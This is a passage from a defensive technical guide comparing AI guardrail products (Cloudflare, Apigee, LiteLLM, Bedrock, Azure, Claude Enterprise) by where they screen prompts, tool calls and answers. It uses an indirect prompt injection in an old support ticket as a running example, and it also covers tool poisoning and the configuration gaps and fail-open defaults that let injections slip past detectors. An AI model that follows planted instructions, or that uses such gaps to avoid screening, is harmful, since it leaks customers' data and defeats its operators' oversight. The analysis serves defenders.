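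A detector that times out therefore fails open, though the other detectors' results still count. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* reserves the value 100 for requests that Cloudflare did not score, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 would let them all through. A company that prefers to fail closed could add a second rule that blocks any request to the assistant with a score of 100.

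Cloudflare attaches the results to the request as fields that firewall rules can use. The right-hand column below shows what the fields might contain if the customer's complaint includes an email address.

| Field | Possible values | The parcel complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt detected | True or false | True |
| Personal data detected | True or false, with categories | True, email address |
| Unsafe topic detected | True or false, with categories | False |
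| Injection score | 1 to 99, low means likely attack | 50 or higher, if the detector is right |
| Token count | An estimate | A few dozen |
| Custom topics | 1 to 99 for each topic, low means relevant | Low for a topic such as "deliveries" |

A lower injection score means a likelier injection, the reverse of Prompt Guard 2's score, so raising the threshold blocks more prompts. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* calls blocking below 30 a good balance for most applications and suggests 50 for a stricter policy or 20 for a more lenient one. It gives no miss rate or false-positive rate for any of these thresholds.

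### From scores to rules

The scores do not affect traffic until an administrator writes a rule that uses them. Because the scores are ordinary firewall fields, a rule can combine them with anything else Cloudflare records about the request. One rule in the documentation blocks a request if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score is below 20. A low bot score means the sender is probably a program.

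Combining signals can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, a million requests contain 100 attacks, and a detector flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. If programs send 60% of the attacks but only 5% of the harmless requests, and the detector's error rates are the same for programs and people, a rule that blocks only flagged requests sent by programs would block about 59 attacks and 500 harmless requests. More than one in ten blocked requests would then be an attack, compared with fewer than one in a hundred using the detector alone. However, the rule would miss 41 attacks instead of one, including every attack that a person types into a browser.

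Rules can also depend on who sends the request. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* describes a financial company whose staff may send card numbers to its assistant from the office network, while the firewall blocks them from anyone outside. The guide suggests service tokens or client certificates if the company needs stronger proof of identity than a network address.

The first blocking rule in the set-up guide stops every prompt that contains personal data, and the guide's test prompt triggers the detector with just an email address. Under that rule, the support assistant would reject a message from any customer who included an email address for a reply. Another page suggests blocking card numbers and only logging email addresses, which suits this assistant much better.

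Operators can limit use by counting the tokens in each prompt. Cloudflare's *Token counting* suggests blocking prompts above 4,000 tokens, or limiting each network address to ten prompts a minute that exceed 2,000 tokens each. The second rule still allows one address to send 14,400 large prompts a day, so it slows abuse but doesn't set a firm limit on the bill. The count also excludes the model's answer, which can be long and expensive even when the prompt is short.

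An administrator can block a request, log it, or send the visitor a challenge. Cloudflare advises customers to observe their own traffic before blocking anything. Its *Log mode versus production mode* describes a log mode with three ready-made rules, one each for personal data, unsafe topics and injection, that log the full request in encrypted form. Staff can then compare real prompts with their scores and choose a threshold. In production mode, the logs record the detection results but not the prompt, which makes a false alarm hard to investigate. Neither mode logs the model's responses.

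### The same pattern in Apigee

Apigee is Google's API gateway. Administrators configure it as a sequence of steps, called policies, that each request passes through, such as checking the caller's key or enforcing a quota. Two policies send text to Model Armor, a separate Google service that screens prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies*, it looks for prompt injection, jailbreaks, malicious web addresses, sensitive data, and content flagged under Google's "responsible AI" categories. The administrator chooses the filters in a template that the policy refers to.

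Apigee's policy for prompts reads much less text than Cloudflare's extraction does. By default, it takes only the last text part of the last message, according to Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy*. Many chat applications resend the whole conversation with every turn, so a filter that reads every message rechecks the old ones each time, and one false alarm early in the conversation could block every later turn. Google's default avoids this, but it leaves the earlier messages in the request unchecked, even though the sender could have changed them. It also skips the first text part when the last message has two. Administrators can configure the policy to read a different field.

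If a filter matches, the gateway returns an error and does not forward the prompt. It also returns an error if Model Armor is unavailable or the call to it fails, so Apigee fails closed by default. Google's list of errors has no separate entry for a timeout, which presumably counts as a failed call.

The "continueOnError" setting lets a request continue after an error. Because Google lists a filter match among those errors, the setting appears to let flagged prompts through too, which would make the policy inspect-only. Apigee still records the results in variables, including whether Model Armor detected an injection and the confidence level. An administrator could add a later step that reads these variables and blocks flagged prompts, while the gateway keeps working during an outage. That step would also need to check the variable that shows whether all the filters ran. Otherwise, a prompt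 that several filters skipped would look the same as one that every filter checked and cleared.

Microsoft and MuleSoft offer similar checks. Microsoft's Azure API Management has a policy that sends each prompt to the Azure AI Content Safety service before the model receives it. Administrators set a severity threshold for each category, such as hate or violence, and can turn on a check for adversarial attacks. MuleSoft's competing gateway has a policy that calls the same Azure service, and administrators can choose whether requests go through when the call fails. Gateways from different companies can therefore use the same detector, so a gateway's brand is a poor guide to how many attacks it will miss.

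### The case for screening at this point

A check at the gateway can cover many applications with one policy. A security team can label a forgotten chatbot and protect it the same day, even if its developers have left. Newfold Digital, which runs the web hosts Bluehost and HostGator, told Cloudflare that most of its teams were building their own safeguards and that gaps were inevitable at the pace they were working. It wanted the firewall to catch what those safeguards missed. This customer statement comes from a product launch and isn't evidence of how well the detectors work, but the problem it describes is common.

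Cloudflare also advertises that customers don't have to change their code, which is true of the screening itself. However, Cloudflare responds to a blocked request with an HTML page by default, which may break a chat window that expects JSON. Its guide therefore includes code for showing a polite message instead.

Another advantage of the gateway is that it has information about the sender. A detector such as Prompt Guard 2 receives only text, whereas the gateway also has the network address, signs of automation, and perhaps a record of the same visitor probing the login page. This information may be some of the most useful evidence of whether a strange message is an attack.

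The gateway also blocks abusive requests before they reach the application's model. Screening takes computation too, and Radwan and Deschamps call Llama Guard "a rather large model", but Cloudflare runs it on its own hardware. Blocking saves the most when an assistant makes several expensive model calls for each question.

### Which of the five messages the gateway reads

Cloudflare's AI detectors scan the customer's message but not the final answer. Radwan and Deschamps described response handling as a major part of the company's plans in 2025, but the August 2026 documentation still covers only incoming prompts. A separate Cloudflare feature can log sensitive data in responses. Apigee can check the answer with its second policy, but the default field locations in both policies match the format of Google's Gemini models, so the administrator would have to change them to fit the format that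 the support assistant uses with its customers.

| Message | Cloudflare, in front of the application | Apigee, in front of the application | Apigee, between application and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User to application | Yes | Yes | Only the text that the application passes on |
| 2. Application to model | No | No | Yes, by default the last text part |
| 3. Tool call | No | No | Yes, by default if the response has no text |
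| 4. Tool result to model | No | No | Yes, if the policy points to the right field |
| 5. Answer to user | Sensitive-data logging only | Yes | Yes, before the application delivers it |

An injection in an old ticket never passes through a gateway in this position, so a better detector there would not catch it. Even if the injection succeeds, the final answer may be an ordinary apology about the parcel.

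The gateway can still catch some attacks. If the customer pastes a suspicious email into the chat, the hidden instructions arrive in message 1, where the gateway can scan them. If the ticket makes the assistant reveal a card number in its answer, a check on message 5 might catch it. The company could also label the web form for submitting tickets, so that Cloudflare scans each ticket when it arrives, before the assistant reads it. None of this covers the delivery company's reply, which comes in by email.

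### Moving the gateway behind the application

The same gateway can check much more if the company places it between the application and the model. With Apigee, the developers would send the application's model requests to Apigee, which would forward them to the provider. The prompt policy could then check the retrieved ticket and the tool result, and the response policy could check the tool call. Cloudflare's firewall can do this only if the company hosts the model behind Cloudflare, because the firewall protects the company's own endpoints. Cloudflare has a separate product, AI Gateway, for calls to outside providers.

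Apigee's default settings leave gaps here too. If the application sends the ticket and the customer's question as two text parts, with the question last, the policy checks only the question. If a tool result arrives as structured data instead of text, the administrator has to point the policy to it. Google Cloud's *SanitizeModelResponse policy* checks the arguments of a tool call only when the response contains no text, and then only those in the last part. If the model writes a sentence and also asks to send an email, the check may cover only the sentence. If it asks to send two emails at once, the check covers only the second.

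An administrator can set the policy to check all the text, but false alarms then become more likely because the text includes the developer's own instructions and help pages full of commands. The assistant also calls the model at least twice in the parcel exchange, once with the question and once with the tool result.

The gateway also loses most of its information about the sender. Every request now comes from the company's own server, so the network address and signs of automation describe that server and not the customer. A limit of ten large prompts a minute per address would apply to all customers combined. Separate limits require changing the application's code to send a customer identifier with each request. A company that wants both kinds of information can run a check at each position.

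Reading the tool call isn't always enough either. Model Armor could flag an email that contains a card number, but to stop a routine complaint from going to an attacker's address, the company would need a rule about which addresses the assistant may write to.

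## LiteLLM: screening at the AI gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway, a proxy between a company's applications and the language models they call. BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, also publishes it as a Python library. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, developers download the package more than 95 million times a month.

Apigee can be deployed in the same position, but an administrator may have to specify which fields hold the text. LiteLLM can already read the message formats of the main model providers. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a check that runs on the gateway receives texts, images, tool definitions and tool calls separately, and can use the message labels to distinguish the developer's instructions from the customer's question. The model will receive all of this as one sequence of tokens, so the gateway is one of the last places where software can sort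 the text by source. If the application pastes an old ticket into the customer's message, however, the ticket has no label of its own, so the check can't use labels to separate it from the customer's question.

### What an AI gateway adds

With a gateway, every application sends its requests to one address in one format. The gateway translates each request into the model provider's format and attaches the right provider key, a secret string that identifies the customer so that the provider can charge for usage. The support assistant holds only a key that the gateway issued, and the company can cancel that key without disturbing other applications. A company that uses three providers without a gateway has to write code for three formats and manage three sets of provider keys.

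The gateway can also count each application's tokens and enforce a budget. Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*, a compilation of Cloudflare's announcements, says that Cloudflare's AI Gateway flags a session as abnormal if it costs more than both an organization-wide limit and the user's 95th percentile over the past 30 days. Cloudflare presumably requires both because about one ordinary session in 20 exceeds the 95th percentile by definition. A sudden jump in spending could mean that someone has stolen a key or that an agent is misbehaving.

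Other functions save money or keep the service running. Cloudflare can answer a repeated request with a stored response without calling the model. It also lets an application call a group of models by a single name, such as "support-fast", and tries the next model in the group if one fails.

This fallback affects security as well as reliability. Ye and colleagues found that some models follow injected commands far more often than others. An outage at one provider could therefore move the support assistant to a model that is much easier to hijack, with no change to the application or its guardrails. It could also send customers' messages to a second company.

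### Four points at which a check can run

LiteLLM provides the points where checks can run, while many of the detectors come from other companies, including Amazon, Google and the security firm Lakera. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes four modes.

| Mode | When the check runs | What it can still stop | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre_call | Before the model call | The prompt, before it reaches the provider | An outside guardrail service, if the company uses one, has the text |
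| during_call | Alongside the model call | The answer, before it reaches the application | The provider has the prompt and charges for the call |
| post_call | After the model answers | The answer or a proposed tool call, unless the gateway has already streamed it | The provider has the prompt and has charged for the answer |
| logging_only | After the exchange | Nothing | The application has the answer and may have acted on it |

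Suppose the customer with the missing parcel includes a card number in the message. Only a pre_call check can keep the number from the model provider. It can block the request, or it can replace the number with a placeholder so that the model can still answer the question about the parcel. The check adds delay because the model can't start until it finishes.

A during_call check runs while the model responds, which hides some or all of the check's delay, but the card number has left the company by the time the check finishes. The check can't reliably mask the number either, because the request may be sent before the edit takes effect. If the check blocks the request, the customer never receives the answer, but the model still finishes writing it. The company pays for the whole call, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a guide to a detector from the security company Gray Swan.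 The guide recommends using this mode with Cygnal only for monitoring.

A post_call check can stop the assistant's email before the application sends it. Cygnal receives the conversation as well as the proposed tool call, so it can judge whether the email fits the customer's complaint. Without that context, an email that forwards the complaint to an unfamiliar address may look routine. But this also means that Gray Swan receives the customer's message and any tool results, even if the company runs no check on the input. When answers are streamed, some custom checks run only after the customer has received the answer, while built-in checks usually hold it back until it passes.

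A logging_only check runs out-of-band. By default, if it flags a request, it doesn't check the response. Staff reviewing the log would see that a suspicious ticket had reached the model, but not whether the check would have flagged the model's response. Administrators can change this default with a setting, and probably should if their staff use the log to investigate attacks.

### Settings that leave gaps

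A LiteLLM guardrail is off by default unless the request specifies it or an administrator has attached it to that traffic, so a developer who forgets to specify it otherwise gets no screening. Setting "default_on" to true makes the guardrail run on every request, even one that specifies no guardrails. In the paid version, administrators can also assign guardrails by key, team or model, and prevent a team from switching them off.

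Another paid feature sets the mode based on a header where the calling program names itself. A company might use it to block bad requests from a chat interface but only log those from a coding tool. Because programs write this header themselves, the feature works for sorting cooperative software but isn't a security control.

Two settings exclude parts of the conversation from the scan. One skips the developer's instructions. This is useful because some desktop assistants send long instructions with every request, and LiteLLM warns that a strict injection filter can block these even when the user's own text is harmless. But it is a bad choice for an application that puts retrieved tickets in the same message as its instructions, because the filter then skips the tickets too. The other setting skips tool results, so the support assistant would receive the delivery company's reply unchecked.

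Coverage also depends on the message format. According to LiteLLM's guide to Lakera's detector, the output check reads answers in OpenAI's older chat format but not in OpenAI's newer Responses format or Anthropic's format. A company that changed formats could lose its output check without seeing an error.

When a detector doesn't respond, what LiteLLM does depends on the integration. With Cygnal, it waits up to 30 seconds and then lets the request through, unless the administrator has set the integration to fail closed. It treats a reply without a valid score the same way.

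### The same detector in two positions

Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3 in both its edge firewall and its AI Gateway, so comparing the two shows how much the point of deployment matters. The gateway version came out in February 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* (2025). Radwan and Deschamps explain that the firewall later adopted the same approach.

At the AI gateway, Llama Guard can screen what the application sends to the model, which may include text from other people, while at the edge firewall it screens only what the customer sends. If the application includes an old ticket in which another customer threatened a driver, the gateway might flag the ticket as violent content and block an innocent question about a parcel. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes the input check as covering "user prompts", so a company should test whether it also covers tool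 results.

The gateway version also checks the model's answer, so Llama Guard may catch a jailbreak that disguises its purpose in the prompt but produces an openly harmful answer. However, according to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, the answer goes unchecked if Cloudflare doesn't recognize the model's type.

The firewall fails open when an analysis times out, while the gateway's behavior depends on its settings. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the administrator has set any category of harmful content to "block", the gateway blocks the request when Llama Guard doesn't respond. If every active category is set only to "flag", the request goes through unchecked. Cloudflare estimates that screening adds about 500 ms per request, and the support assistant makes at least two model requests for each question.

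Liao, in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, presents lower costs as a benefit, because a blocked prompt uses no tokens at the model provider. The saving is probably small. Blocking the 1% of requests that the detector flagged in the earlier example would cut the model bill by about 1%, if those requests cost the same as others. But the company would pay for Llama Guard on every request, so it would save money only if each check cost less than 1% of a typical model call.

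At launch, the gateway's guardrails covered harmful content but not prompt injection. Cloudflare has since added the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2. That detector missed most indirect injections in Fomin's test, but it could still catch some in the support desk's old tickets, which never reach the edge firewall.

The gateway can also log prompts, answers and verdicts together, so it keeps more evidence than the firewall does in production mode. These logs make false alarms easier to investigate, but they also give the company another store of customer messages to protect.

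### What the gateway covers in the parcel exchange

An AI gateway handles most of the conversation with the model, but it doesn't carry out the model's requests.

| Step | Does it pass through the AI gateway? |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer's message | Only the part that the application passes on |
| 2. Assembled prompt, with the old ticket | Yes, in the first model call |
| 3. Proposed email | Yes, in the model's response |
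| The application sends the email | No |
| 4. Delivery company's reply | Yes, when the application sends it to the model |
| 5. Answer to the customer | Yes, before the application delivers it |

The proposed email is the most useful thing for the gateway to check, because the application hasn't sent it yet. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* lets administrators allow or deny tools by name, with a default for tools that match no rule. The support assistant needs its email tool, and a rule based only on the tool's name would allow every email or block them all. But a custom guardrail receives the details of each tool call, so a developer could write a short check that rejects any recipient outside an approved list. The check would need no threshold, and it would work however persuasive the injection was because it wouldn't have to judge the wording.

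The check still relies on the application doing what the model proposed. If the model asks to email "the delivery company" and the application looks up the address, the gateway can check the name but not the address. The application has already sent the email by the time the company's reply reaches the gateway, so blocking the reply can only stop instructions in it from influencing the assistant's next step.

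The gateway also misses any request sent directly to a model provider. This can happen when a developer leaves an old provider key in a test script or a team opens its own account. The company can reduce such requests by storing provider keys only in the gateway, cancelling older ones, and blocking its servers from connecting to providers directly. It can also compare each provider's invoice with the gateway's token count. A large difference would suggest that someone is using the company's account without going through the gateway, but the comparison wouldn't reveal accounts that teams opened themselves.

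### Gateways for tool traffic

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a written description that helps the model decide when to use it. An MCP gateway sits between agents and these servers. LiteLLM's *What Is an MCP Gateway?* describes it as extending the AI gateway from model calls to tool use. According to LiteLLM's *MCP Overview*, agents reach all their tools at one fixed address, and administrators can set permissions by key, team or organization.

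If the support assistant sends email through an MCP server behind this gateway, the gateway handles both the model's proposal to send the email and the request that triggers it. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes checks at three stages.

The first check covers the tool's description. Because the model reads the description, whoever controls the MCP server can hide an injection there, an attack known as tool poisoning. A server's owner could also change a harmless description after the company has approved the tool. LiteLLM can scan the descriptions whenever an agent requests the list of tools. If a guardrail blocks a description, the gateway removes the tool from the list, alerts administrators, and refuses calls to it even from agents that already have its name.

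The gateway can then check the details of each call before forwarding it. For the support assistant, these include the email's recipient and text. If the gateway blocks the call, the server never receives it, so the email is not sent even if the application has no checks of its own.

After the tool runs, the gateway can scan the result before the model reads it. It can remove a card number from the delivery company's reply or reject the whole reply. By default, the model receives an error in place of a blocked result and can continue working. This suits a tool that only looks up an order, but if the tool sends email, the model may treat the error as a failed send and send the message again. Administrators can make the whole request fail instead.

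LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* warns that, by default, every authenticated caller can use every MCP tool unless an administrator restricts access. Tool calls also don't inherit the guardrails named in the original request, so a company could screen the conversation but not the tool calls. If a custom guardrail doesn't support the chosen mode, LiteLLM logs an error and starts without the guardrail, which nobody will notice unless they read the start-up log.

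The MCP gateway can't inspect what a server does after it accepts a call. A faulty or malicious email server could send an extra copy elsewhere and report only the one the assistant asked for. The gateway also misses tools that the application runs through its own code.

### One place that holds every key

An AI gateway lets a company store provider keys in fewer places, but anyone who takes control of it may get all of them. If the gateway logs prompts, they may also get customers' messages. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Sonatype say that LiteLLM's position between applications and providers often gives it access to keys and other secrets, so attackers can steal them without breaking into the providers.

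On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the index Python programmers install packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

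The attackers got in through Trivy, an Aqua Security vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own software. They had already compromised the scanner, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that it exposed a publishing token. LiteLLM's prompt guardrails were irrelevant to this attack because they inspect messages to and from models, not the gateway's own code.

Companies running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, avoided the malware because the image pinned its components to specific versions. Many other users lacked this protection. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two compromised versions. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the compromised versions.

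The number of victims is much less certain, because one organization can download a package many times and automated systems make many of the downloads. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines were exposed. CloudSEK describes the figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The number of pipelines is about nine times the number of downloads, so either most of those pipelines got the package another way, such as from an internal copy, or the estimate is too high.

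LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack, but attackers compromised it again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the second attack to May, when the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but didn't cancel the key. An attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories and released another version containing credential-stealing malware.

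That version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers also distributed malicious packages through Docker this time. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models those credentials gave them access to.

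A company can protect itself from this kind of attack by pinning the exact version it installs and waiting before it upgrades, since users who installed nothing new during either attack didn't receive the malware. It can limit the damage from any other break-in by giving each provider key a low spending limit and deleting prompt logs it no longer needs. If it suspects a theft, it has to replace every key the gateway holds.

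## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: checking a response while it streams

Most chat applications stream their answers, showing each word soon after the model writes it, because a long answer can take ten seconds or more to finish. Streaming makes an answer harder to filter because the user may have read the text before a detector has enough of it to judge. Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service through which companies call models from several developers, lets each customer choose whether to hold text back until a filter has checked it or show it immediately while the filter runs.

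### The policies on offer

A Bedrock guardrail is a saved set of policies. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six types.

| Policy | What it looks for | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | An abusive answer |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the company describes | A question about where to invest savings |
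| Word filters | Exact words or phrases | A competitor's name |
| Sensitive information filters | Personal data, and patterns that the company adds | A card number |
| Contextual grounding checks | Claims that the source material doesn't support, and irrelevant answers | An invented refund deadline |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Conflicts with a set of logical rules | A refund that the company's rules don't allow |

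None of these policies covers the reasoning that some models write before they answer, so an application that shows customers this reasoning shows it unfiltered.

Administrators choose a strength for each content filter. At high strength, a guardrail blocks text even when its detector has low confidence that the text is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A detect-only setting lets staff test a strength on real traffic without affecting users. They may need to repeat the test because AWS updates the detectors automatically, as AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains.

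With Bedrock's basic InvokeModel call, the prompt-attack filter works only if the application puts tags around the user's text, because the developer's own instructions can resemble an attack (AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the procedure). But once a prompt contains tags, Bedrock skips everything outside them, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. If the support assistant tags only the customer's question, Bedrock applies none of the guardrail's policies to the old ticket.

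The grounding check gives each answer one score for how well the source material supports it and another for how well it addresses the question. Suppose a company promises on its help page to issue refunds within 14 days. An answer promising refunds within three days is ungrounded, while an accurate answer about changing a password is irrelevant to a customer who asked about refunds. The guardrail blocks answers that score below a threshold the administrator sets. It checks claims only against the source material, so if that material includes an old support ticket with a false claim, an answer that repeats the claim could still pass.

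Turning on this check can accidentally disable others. The developer has to mark which text is the source and which is the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that Bedrock exempts the marked text from every other policy unless the developer also marks it for general screening. At the support desk, the source would be the retrieved help pages and tickets, and the question would be the customer's message. A developer who wanted only to catch invented answers could therefore stop the prompt-attack filter from checking any of this text.

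### Checking text from other models

A company can apply the same policies to models outside Bedrock, such as OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini. The application sends the text to the ApplyGuardrail API and labels it as input or output. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the reply lists any policy the text broke and includes either the company's standard refusal or a masked copy of the text as a replacement. In one example, the guardrail replaces the name "Zaid" with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. The reply can also include the total number of characters and how many the guardrail checked, which would help a developer notice a skipped ticket.

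ApplyGuardrail doesn't manage the stream from an outside model, so the application or a gateway has to collect the text and decide when to send it. Kong's API gateway has a policy that does this. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives the example of collecting 50 tokens before each check. A smaller number lets the gateway reject a bad answer sooner but requires more calls to AWS. By default, the policy checks only the input, so an administrator who wants to screen answers has to change that setting.

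### Holding chunks until they pass

Bedrock uses synchronous streaming by default. It collects one or more chunks of the answer, checks them, and then releases them to the customer if they pass, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

The customer can still receive part of a bad answer. If the seventh chunk fails the check, the first six are already on the screen. This does little harm when the problem is a single abusive sentence, but dangerous instructions may become recognisable only near the end. The application has to hold back the entire answer to judge it as a whole before showing any of it.

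Bedrock treats an answer as relevant if any chunk of it is relevant, so it can't rule an answer irrelevant until the last chunk arrives. AWS warns that a streaming application may show a customer an entire irrelevant answer before the guardrail marks it.

Chunk size also affects whether a filter catches personal data. Bedrock's agent feature runs a check every 50 characters (eight or nine words) by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). If a filter read each chunk in isolation, a 19-character card number, including spaces, at a random position would be split between two chunks 36% of the time, and neither part would look like a card number. With 200-character chunks, this would happen 9% of the time. A filter can avoid the problem by rereading the end of the previous chunk. AWS's page on streaming doesn't explain whether Bedrock does this, but a company could find out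 by testing long answers with card numbers in different places.

### Showing text first and checking behind

In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk to the customer immediately and checks it in the background. If a chunk fails, Bedrock blocks the ones that follow. AWS warns that inappropriate text may appear until the check finishes, and gives no limit on how long that takes.

Bedrock doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode. To mask a card number, the filter has to replace it before Bedrock sends the text, but an asynchronous check finds the number after the customer's browser has already received it.

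Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, offers the same choice. By default, it holds text in a buffer until the filter has checked it. For the asynchronous filter, Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that a flag will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. In Microsoft's sample output, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the service sends about 990 characters before the copyright filter stops it.

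Microsoft strongly recommends that applications using this mode read the filter's messages as they arrive and act on them, for example by removing flagged text from the screen. It suggests the mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft promises to defend its customers against some copyright claims, but that promise may not cover protected material that the filter flags only after the user has received it. In 2023, only customers Microsoft had approved could use the asynchronous filter, but now any customer can turn it on.

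### How long the customer waits

The delay depends on how much text the filter holds. Assume the model produces its first token after 0.5 seconds and then 50 tokens a second, the answer is 500 tokens long, and each check takes 0.1 seconds. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of Bedrock.

time to first text = time to first token + (tokens held ÷ tokens per second) + time for one check

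For the whole answer, this is 0.5 + 500/50 + 0.1 = 10.6 seconds. For 50-token chunks, it is 0.5 + 50/50 + 0.1 = 1.6 seconds. The third row of the table uses the 50-character interval and assumes about four characters per token.

| What the filter does | First text appears | Answer complete | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the whole answer | 10.6 s | 10.6 s | 1 |
| Holds 50-token chunks | 1.6 s | 10.6 s | 10 |
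| Holds 50-character chunks | About 0.9 s | 10.6 s | About 40 |
| Checks 50-token chunks after display | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | 10 |

With 50-token chunks, the customer waits 1.1 seconds longer for the first words than with no filter, but only 0.1 seconds longer for the last ones. The filter checks each chunk while the model writes the next, so the delays don't accumulate. They would accumulate if checking a chunk took longer than writing one. If each check took two seconds and the checks ran one at a time, the same answer would finish after 21.5 seconds.

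Asynchronous checking therefore saves about one second at the start of this answer, but the beginning of a bad chunk stays on the screen for 1.1 seconds before the flag arrives, long enough to read a few words.

False alarms add up across chunks, as they do across the segments of a long document, so very small chunks are a worse compromise than they may appear in the table. If errors are independent and each check has a 1% false-positive rate, going from ten checks to forty would raise the share of harmless answers interrupted from about 10% to 33%. An answer cut off mid-sentence is also likely to annoy a customer more than a polite refusal at the start.

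### Why an input check can be free

The customer's message is complete before the model starts, so a filter can check it while the model works on the answer. Under the same assumptions, running the check first delays the first token from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. If the check and the model start together, the check finishes at 0.1 seconds and the first token is ready at 0.5, so the wait is the longer of the two times instead of their sum.

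The application has to hold the answer until the check finishes. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, offers this kind of check and holds the response until both the model and the guardrail are done. A slow detector would still add delay. An LLM judge that took 1.5 seconds, like the one GovTech uses, would delay the first token by one second. But if the application also held the output in 50-token chunks, the customer would see nothing before 1.6 seconds anyway, so the judge would add no delay.

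Bedrock runs a guardrail's input policies at the same time, so the input check takes about as long as the slowest policy. When it blocks a message, Bedrock discards the model's work and charges only for the check, whereas in LiteLLM's during_call mode the company also pays for the model call. When Bedrock blocks an answer, the company pays for the answer and for the input and output checks.

An output filter can't get the same head start, because the text it needs to read doesn't exist until the model writes it.

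### What a late flag can still fix

Whether asynchronous checking is acceptable depends on what the company can undo after the flag arrives.

| What got through | What the company can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive sentence | Remove it from the screen and apologise | The customer may have read it |
| A wrong refund deadline | Send a correction | Anything the customer did in the meantime |
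| Another customer's home address | Remove it and notify that customer | The reader may know the address |
| A password or access key | Cancel it | Any use before the cancellation |
| An email to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has the contents |

Asynchronous checking can protect an ordinary customer from an occasional bad answer, such as an unprovoked insult, by removing it from the screen. It offers much less protection against a user who is trying to get a bad answer. Someone trying to extract another customer's records can save everything that reaches the browser, even if the page later removes it. Removal may also come too late when a program reads the response, because the program may act on each line as it arrives.

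Secrets also leak too quickly for a late check to help. At 50 tokens a second, a card number streams in under half a second, even at one token per character. Synchronous masking keeps the number from the customer, but copies may remain. AWS notes that content blocked by a guardrail can still appear as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs, which administrators can turn off.

Even if the company streams the support assistant's text, it should hold each tool call until the filter has checked it. Otherwise the assistant could send an email before the filter finishes checking the request. Nobody would notice an email leaving 0.1 seconds later, whereas customers watch an answer appear word by word.

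Synchronous mode alone doesn't solve this on Bedrock. According to AWS, the sensitive information filter doesn't check the details that a model passes to a tool or the results that the tool returns. If the assistant puts a customer's card number in an email to the delivery company, the filter won't mask the number or block the email in either streaming mode.

The application can fill the gap by submitting the email's text for a separate check before sending it. ApplyGuardrail can do this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced another call, InvokeGuardrailChecks, for agents that take many steps. A developer can request different checks at each step, such as prompt-attack detection on the delivery company's reply and personal-data detection on the outgoing email. Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, according to AWS's *Use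 the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. The call never blocks anything itself, so the email still goes out unless the developer's code stops it when the score is too high.

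## Claude Enterprise: out-of-band export and inline hooks compared

A company can put a filter into an application it builds itself, but it has less control over a finished product such as Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's subscription for giving an organization's staff access to Claude models. Messages go from the employee's device to Anthropic's servers, so the company depends on the access Anthropic gives it. Anthropic's Compliance API exports records afterwards, while its inference hooks hold each request until a server the company chooses approves it.

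If the company had built the support assistant from the earlier examples on Anthropic's ordinary developer API, neither tool would screen it, because hooks don't cover that traffic and the Compliance API doesn't export its prompts or answers. Suppose instead that a support employee handles the parcel complaint in Cowork, Claude's agent for office work, which can read the company's tickets and send email.

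### What the Compliance API exports

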